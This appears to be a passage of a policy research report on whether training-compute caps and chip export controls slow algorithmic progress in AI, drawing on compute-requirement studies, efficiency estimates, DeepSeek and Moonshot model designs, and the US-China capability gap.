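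A chip shortage speeds up efficiency research, as in the first row, only if a laboratory improves its methods faster than it would have with all the chips it wanted. Methods improve quickly even without a shortage, so even a large gain by a restricted laboratory is compatible with s below 1. This applies to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which commentators often cite as proof that a shortage speeds up efficiency research.

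## How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

How far a limit lowers q, the productivity of efficiency research, depends on how much compute it takes to invent a better training method.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

Peter Barnett tried to measure how much algorithmic progress depends on compute in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. He started from two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their training. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers used, including those inherited from earlier versions. They range from the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, to ways of splitting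 one training run across many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used by every model trained for the original paper, including side experiments, and recorded the total speed of the chips. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of what GPT-2 used two years later, on eight chips with a combined speed less than a tenth of one H100's. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a few training steps are enough to check them. But those steps can need a lot of hardware. Testing one method for splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

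Barnett then counted how many of the innovations a compute cap would have ruled out. Limiting each project to the total compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, and so would limiting it to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects export controls to do little to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough chips for this kind of research.

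These caps are far stricter than a limit on single training runs. They cover everything a research project computes, and Grok 4 used 250,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. None of the 36 innovations took as much as 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's run, so a cap at Grok 4's size would not have stopped any of the published experiments.

The finding that half of the innovations would survive looks weaker when they are sorted by date. In Barnett's table, 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 used less than GPT-2's compute, and none of the eight from 2024 did. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, FLOP rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware speed rose 2.14-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the rise. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation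 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The trend has two possible explanations, with different implications for a cap. Ideas that take little compute to develop may be running out, in which case a tight cap on research compute would slow progress more each year. Or researchers may use whatever chips they have, in which case they could manage with fewer. Barnett found that compute use and available hardware rise together, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. He points out that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the published figures are not minimum requirements.

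Other gaps in the data make the research appear to need less compute than it does. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and they often leave out later checks that a method still helps in large models. It is hard to say how much this matters, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest that laboratories use far more compute on such work than on the final runs. Barnett's list also leaves out post-training (the later stages of training) and any methods the closed laboratories have developed for themselves. The eight-H100 result is less certain than the GPT-2 one, because 13 papers, including all eight from 2024, don't give enough detail about their hardware.

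### Methods that pay off only at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, although some save far more compute than others. The usual measure of these savings is compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses it to sort innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or do harm in small models but help a lot in large ones.

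The largest gains they estimate are all compute-dependent, and all come from other people's published results. The Transformer gives a 20- to 50-fold gain over earlier designs. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, give 7- to 11-fold, and sparse attention, which lets each word look back at only some of the earlier words, gives 4.8- to 7-fold. Among the compute-independent innovations, rotary embeddings (a better way of encoding word order) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range) each give a 1.7-fold gain.

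All of the compute-dependent methods that Sanderson and colleagues studied change attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. They suggest this is why the methods depend on compute. The computation that attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, so reducing it helps most in big models handling long texts, while in a small model the methods mainly add overhead. The researchers accept that the pattern may be a coincidence, since they looked at only a few methods.

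The paper also reports its own experiments on small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each version was trained for 50,000 steps to measure how soon it matched the unmodified model's final error. Three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold efficiency gain in the smaller model, which is the paper's headline figure. Sparse attention cut the smaller model's efficiency to 0.52 times that of the unmodified version, and multi-query attention, which mainly makes finished models cheaper to run, cut it to 0.67 times. In the larger model both had little effect, at 0.96 and 0.93 times.

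The experiments only weakly support the two categories. The 3.5-fold gain fell to 1.8-fold in the larger model, which is odd for methods that are supposed to work equally well at every scale. The compute-dependent methods never produced a net gain, so the experiments don't show the large gains that define the group. Some of the published comparisons are also loose. For example, the 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts compares the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model, which differ in many other ways.

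Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Most later refinements gave the same gain at every scale, and their combined gain was less than tenfold.

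Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers brought a 352-fold efficiency gain, and that a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text brought another 3.7-fold gain. These estimates are extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the training compute typical of notable models in 2023. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the gain since 2012 that they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is unreliable because the extrapolation covers about four orders of magnitude, but the two changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference in scaling is off by a quarter.

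This helps reconcile the two sets of findings. The Transformer was among the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to invent, but its benefits depend the most on scale. A cap could leave invention largely unaffected and still prevent developers from getting the full benefit of what they invent. It could also make good methods harder to recognise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from 2026, quotes a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues worry about the reverse, that some methods look useless in small tests and nobody tries them at the scale where they would work.

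In the cap model, scale dependence makes progress slower under a cap and the jump at its end larger, but it changes total progress less. Part of the assumed threefold yearly gain in efficiency would come from training larger models, so developers would lose that part under a cap and recover it when they trained larger models again. In the extreme case where 88% of the yearly gain comes from scale, methods would improve only about 1.14-fold a year under the cap, and the 25-fold hardware step at the end would equal nearly two years of ordinary progress instead of 14 months. Developers would then catch up to where they would have been without a cap, provided they had found the right methods in the meantime.

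The share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute is probably well below 88%. The period Gundlach and colleagues studied includes two unusually large changes, and they did not test improvements in training data experimentally. Epoch AI's essay argues that much of the measured progress comes from better data, which may depend less on scale, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

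### Whether researchers can replace compute

How much a shortage hurts research also depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing chips by thinking harder, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

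ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ is high if a laboratory buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages.

This gives σ = 2.58, meaning that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu's alternative equation gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate can't be distinguished from zero. If σ were zero, adding more of one input would not help without more of the other.

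The two equations give different results because they count research compute differently. Over the decade, the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages and laboratories used far more FLOP per employee, so the basic equation implies that compute and staff substitute easily for each other. But models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a current model, research compute should be counted as the number of experiments of that size a laboratory can afford. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

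The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the alternative equation, which may explain much of the low estimate. The basic estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that separates substitutes from complements.

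No estimate from 2026 seems to improve on Whitfill and Wu's. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, but does not estimate, a σ between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research. For comparison, an earlier forum post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

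The uncertainty matters less for a mild shortage than for a severe one. The table shows how much research a laboratory could still do after losing compute, calculated with the same type of production function as Whitfill and Wu. The calculation assumes that staff numbers stay constant and that compute and staff each made up half of research costs at the start.

| Research compute remaining | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0 |
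|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 73% | 69% | 50% |
| A tenth | 46% | 24% | 10% |

These percentages are rough values for q.

### How fast methods improve

The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, *a*, is the other uncertain number in the cap model. Estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

The lower estimates mostly concern pre-training or prices. Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given pre-training result fell by a factor of three each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the price of running open models, after adjusting for falling hardware costs. Its figure therefore measures how cheaply a finished model runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive,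 Dario Amodei.

Higher estimates use broader tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, combined many tests into one scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell.

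| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pre-training methods against a 2012-style LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 |
| Ho and others (2024) | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Compute for a given pre-training result |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3-fold | Cost of running open models, without hardware gains |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Compute for a given score across many tests |
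| Epoch AI's essay | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Personal best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted average) | Lowest compute yet used to reach a given score |

The MIRI figure describes how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier than reaching a new capability, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Small samples also produce extreme estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year if extrapolated. Epoch AI's essay treats such results as outliers.

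The essay's guess of a tenfold gain per year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. It would imply a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is why the essay gives so much weight to better data. Training models to pass particular tests can also inflate their scores. For a cap on the largest training runs, a gain of between threefold and tenfold seems more relevant than 60-fold, because the developers it restrains would have no stronger model to copy.

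The value of a greatly affects what a cap achieves while it is in force. Over two years with s = 0.7, methods improve 4.7-fold if a is 3, 25-fold if a is 10 and about 300-fold if a is 60. If a is 10, better methods alone would make up for the 25-fold increase in training compute that the cap prevented. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the range from threefold to 60-fold and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a training threshold, and probably restrict some research as well.

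### What range of s the evidence allows

The range for s = d × q comes from the ranges of d and q. In the table, d, the shift of effort towards saving compute, runs from 1 (no change) to 1.4. For a chip shortage, q comes from the substitution estimates. Under a cap on single runs, q depends on how much researchers lose by not testing methods at larger scales. Nobody has measured that loss, so the table uses an assumed range of 0 to 30%.

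| Limit | q | s |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Chip shortage that halves research compute | 0.5 to 0.73 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Chip shortage that leaves a tenth of research compute | 0.1 to 0.46 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The upper end for a cap is probably too high, since it assumes a laboratory that had put only half its effort into efficiency and that loses nothing by working at a smaller scale. Diminishing returns would lower it further, so 1.2 is a more realistic ceiling. Overshoot looks unlikely under a chip shortage unless the shortage is mild. A cap on research itself would probably lower s even more, because newer methods take much more compute to develop.

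If hardware keeps growing, raising a from 3 to 10 changes developers' position after a two-year cap on single training runs by only about a month. They end up four months behind the path without a cap instead of three if s is 0.7, and three months ahead of it instead of two if s is 1.2.

If AI systems do research, s may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or chips only if each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined measure of test results) made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current effect at about 9%, and rising.

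## What Chinese laboratories achieved under chip restrictions

Chinese laboratories offer the best real-world test of whether a chip shortage speeds up efficiency research, because the United States has restricted their supply since October 2022. The restriction was mild at first, requiring a licence only for chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that does arithmetic just as fast but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed.

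*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two RAND researchers, says that the H800 matched the H100's performance and that its sale was a mistake. The Commerce Department noticed the problem within a month but changed the rule only in October 2023, so for a year Chinese companies could lawfully buy chips almost as good as the best. DeepSeek trained its best-known model, V3, on H800s. The new rule dropped the test of link speed, so the H800, whose TPP equals the H100's, now needed a licence too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is 6.7 times slower than an H100, which puts its TPP at about 2,400.

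### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute, memory and link time

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described its design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's engineers wrote that they had matched each design decision to the limits of their hardware. They relied mainly on four methods.

The first is mixture of experts, which saves arithmetic. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small specialised networks, called experts, and one shared expert. For each token, the layer scores all 256, runs the eight with the highest scores along with the shared one, and adds up the results. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion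 tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much compute, but a model without experts wouldn't need that many parameters to be as good. The 7- to 11-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues report is probably a better guide to how much compute the design saved.

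Mixture of experts wastes chips if too many tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips holding the others have to wait. Earlier developers discouraged this with a training penalty that can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustment to each expert's score, which it lowers for overloaded experts and raises for underused ones after every training step.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mostly when people use the finished model. As a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, called the KV cache, fills the chip's memory in long texts. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and rebuilds the rest when it needs them, a saving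 of about 98%. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a smaller saving of up to 93.3%, probably because it compares against a model whose cache was already fairly compact.

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones saves memory and in theory doubles a chip's speed. But an 8-bit format covers only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force a scaling that rounds the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups of numbers separately. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the running total to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.

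The fourth method reduces the time lost to communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that each chip computes on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers (50 gigabytes a second) once for each server it needs to reach, and faster links inside that server (160 gigabytes a second) then carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip, or 15%, to manage this traffic.

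| Method | What it saves | What existed before October 2022 | Connection with the H800's slower links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Large language models with experts, from 2017 to 2021 | Indirect: it saves arithmetic, where the H800 equals the H100, and adds traffic between chips |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory | Other ways of shrinking the cache, from 2019. DeepSeek published its own in 2024 | None: both chips have 80 gigabytes |
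| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time, memory and data sent | 8-bit training methods, by 2022 | Slight: smaller numbers travel faster |
| Communication scheduling | Time on the links | Simpler schedules, from 2018 | Direct |

Only the communication work looks like a response to the restrictions in the 2022 rule, and only in part. The slowest link in DeepSeek's cluster was the network between servers, which runs at a speed also common in H100 clusters. A laboratory training the same model on H100s would have hit much the same bottleneck.

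Of the four methods, mixture of experts raises algorithmic efficiency, while the communication schedule and 8-bit training mostly get more work out of each chip-hour. This resembles how Lancashire mills learned to handle Indian cotton.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

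DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff costs. If V3's final run made up the same share of research compute as at the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied (12.3% and 22.6%), DeepSeek's research compute for the model would have cost between $25 million and $45 million. That range is a guess based on two other firms, but it is a better figure to compare with an American company's research budget. The $5.6 million is better compared with the cost of another single run, such as the estimated $490 million for Grok 4, a much stronger model released seven months later.

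In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this extra training added less than a fifth to V3's compute. RAND puts R1's running cost at 4% of that of o1, OpenAI's comparable model, but adds that DeepSeek's profit margins may have been thin. A low price also doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on both cost and performance.

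### From V3 to DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's later work has concentrated on making attention more efficient for very long texts. In 2025 the company introduced its own form of sparse attention, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combined with compression. One type of layer merges neighbouring entries in the KV cache, selects the relevant ones from the shortened list, and also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. Another type compresses much more heavily but attends to all the remaining entries.

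The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. On a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the cache that the previous model, V3.2, needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. These savings apply to running the models on very long texts, so they aren't comparable with the yearly gains in training efficiency discussed earlier. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, a training procedure that reaches a given result in fewer steps, and stored the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. In September 2026 it released *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which uses a second version of compressed sparse attention in all but two of its 40 layers. The company's stated aim was to make agents that work on long tasks cheaper to run.

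The six-operations rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for V4's pre-training, three times V3's. The models came out about 16 months apart, long enough for frontier training compute to grow more than eightfold on its usual trend. DeepSeek seems to have fallen further behind in compute while its methods kept improving, though the estimate leaves out post-training compute, which may have grown a lot.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, went further in the same direction with Kimi K3, which it announced in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token passes through only 16 of 896 experts, a smaller share than V3's 8 of 256. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes two design changes. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache in most layers with a fixed-size store, which codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes as a single grid of 128 by 128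 numbers. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, where a standard model adds them all together.

Moonshot claims that these changes, with better data and training recipes, gave K3 about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. At launch the company hadn't disclosed how many parameters are active or what data it used, so outsiders could not check the figure. Its engineers ran some of the published tests on H20s instead of the H100s used in the official versions, which suggests that H20s were the chips they had available.

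### Did the shortage cause the gains?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after DeepSeek's success set off a 3% fall in the Nasdaq stock index, calls the new Chinese methods a "direct result" of American controls. It argues that "Scarcity fosters innovation" because companies with plentiful compute feel less pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers knew they could not reach the top just by adding more chips. The legal scholar Angela Zhang has made a similar argument.

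In its reply, RAND accepts that scarcity may push laboratories towards efficiency, but argues that all laboratories pursue efficiency anyway, and that a shortage also reduces the number of experiments they can run and the scale at which they can use what they find. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the chip embargo as his company's main constraint. In the terms used earlier, Brookings describes d, the shift in effort, and RAND describes q, the loss in productivity. Neither commentary estimates d or q.

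RAND adds that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field. This argument is weak because startups lack many things besides chips, and because a laboratory can improve its methods unusually fast and still have worse models than a rival with a hundred times the hardware.

RAND's better argument is that DeepSeek's efficiency was on trend, with the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and used 6.2 times less, which matches the reduction expected from that trend.

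The match depends on RAND's description of V3 as a "GPT-4-level" model, but V3 was clearly better than GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3's March 2025 update scores 136.5 and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic first released in June 2024 and for which Epoch AI gives a speculative training compute estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On that comparison, the compute needed fell eightfold in six months. A threefold yearly trend would have produced a 1.7-fold fall, and a tenfold trend a 3.2-fold fall. Eightfold in six months is equivalent to 64-fold a year, close to MIRI's highest catch-up rate of 60-fold, though MIRI's data probably include DeepSeek's own models.

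Epoch AI's figures for models released in the months after V3 allow a wider comparison. The scores are uncertain by a few points in either direction, and the compute estimates for GPT-5 and the American models of early 2025 are less certain than those for DeepSeek.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
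| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

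R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, but Grok 3 was inefficient by American standards too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it with a tenth of its compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer comparison for R1. It used eight times R1's compute and scored two points higher. Alibaba and OpenAI then used almost the same compute to train Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b respectively, and Qwen3 scored nearly six points more. On the table's figures, Chinese laboratories therefore achieved more capability per FLOP.

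Chinese laboratories may look more efficient than American ones partly because American companies publish little about their smaller models, which compete most directly with Chinese ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in April 2025, three months before Qwen3 reached 145.3, and nobody outside the company knows what it took to train. RAND's own example of an efficient American model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 127.3, far below DeepSeek's V3, which came out two months later.

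K3 is a further test because Moonshot developed it well after the 2023 rule had cut off the H800. Its 2.5-fold gain over K2, which was about a year old, is no faster than the threefold yearly gain that Ho and others at Epoch AI found for the field. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but if the shortage had sharply sped up Moonshot's research, the company's own headline figure ought to be higher.

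### Other explanations for Chinese efficiency

DeepSeek was also less short of chips than people who argue from scarcity assume. Before the controls began, it had built what RAND calls Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s. That cluster can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, one and a half times as many as the 2,048 H800s used to train V3. A laboratory with a second, larger cluster free for experiments would have had a q not far below 1. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory that had to start with H20s could achieve.

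Chinese companies may have had even more compute, through smuggling or by renting chips abroad. Brookings mentions both routes but described the suggestion that DeepSeek had undisclosed chips as unsubstantiated. Chinese laboratories may also have gained capability with less compute by distilling American models, though several deny having relied on this. If extra chips or distillation played a large part, the compute figures for Chinese models understate the resources used to develop them.

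Chinese laboratories were also short of money, which export controls don't explain. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, although state funding makes the true Chinese figure higher. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence count more than 1,100 language models in China and describe a price war among their makers. Scarce funding and a price war give companies good reason to cut costs whether or not they can buy H100s.

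The savings they chose also fit commercial pressure at least as well as chip scarcity. RAND describes the H20 as having high memory bandwidth, which makes it suitable for running models, but little arithmetic speed. A laboratory limited to H20s would probably economise on arithmetic first, but V4 cut the cache by 90% and arithmetic by 73%. This is only weak evidence, because the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, which may have made memory scarce for Chinese chipmakers.

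It is therefore unproven that s was above 1 for Chinese laboratories. They probably shifted effort towards efficiency, and they may well have led American laboratories in capability per FLOP during 2025. But that lead has several possible causes, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with all the chips it wanted.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months, partly because analysts use different units. Some estimate how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current level, while others compare scores on a test.

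The gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, has been fairly stable. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. In spring 2026 DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI put the same model eight months behind. V4 did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's published ones, especially on abstract reasoning, software and cybersecurity, though it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. CAISI also found that the gap was widening. The Decoder noted that the agency probably has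 a political agenda, and that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months, because a few per cent can represent several months of work. The Stanford report concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference on a test called LiveBench at 3% in October, down from 9% in May, with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 81.1 and Anthropic's best model at 83.4. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable parameters, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points on its index. That is about 5% of a score around 150, but it corresponds to four months, and to roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores also bunch together when leading models approach a test's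 maximum.

Results for a single model can vary just as much. The day after its launch, Kimi K3 ranked above every American model in front-end coding on Arena, a site that compares models head to head, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's broader index. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed the two strongest American models overall.

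K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity tests. CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute had it try to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. These tests cover one field, and the institutes called them preliminary. In earlier tests, the British institute had found that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

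A gap of about seven months is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used in the cap model, seven months corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference. Kimi K2 Thinking used about one-sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5. If both figures are right, Moonshot got about three times as much from each FLOP, through better methods or by learning from existing models. The calculation relies on a speculative figure for GPT-5 and can't separate those two causes.

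The most recent evidence, from late November 2026, suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models is growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. Epoch AI estimated that an earlier Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware says the gap has probably widened since newer American models came out, and that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. It links this risk to tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia and to better defences against distillation, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. The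 new rules and defences are only weeks or months old, so any efficiency research they prompt would not yet have reached a released model.

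## How efficiency methods spread to laboratories with more compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods and release their models' parameters. Developers with far more chips, including those that train the world's strongest models, can therefore also use any efficiency gain that a chip shortage produced.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as converting money into FLOP, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and FLOP into performance, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency. In what they call the access effect, an improvement in either rate makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000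 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. In what they call the performance effect, the same improvement lets every developer get better performance from a fixed budget, and developers with the largest budgets use it to reach capabilities nobody had before.

Suppose a small laboratory has 1 unit of compute and a large one has 10. The small laboratory publishes a method that triples algorithmic efficiency, and the large one adopts it in full. Their effective compute rises to 3 and 30 units, so the large laboratory still has 10 times as much. The small laboratory can now train models that used to need 3 units, and the large one can train a model that no laboratory could train before.

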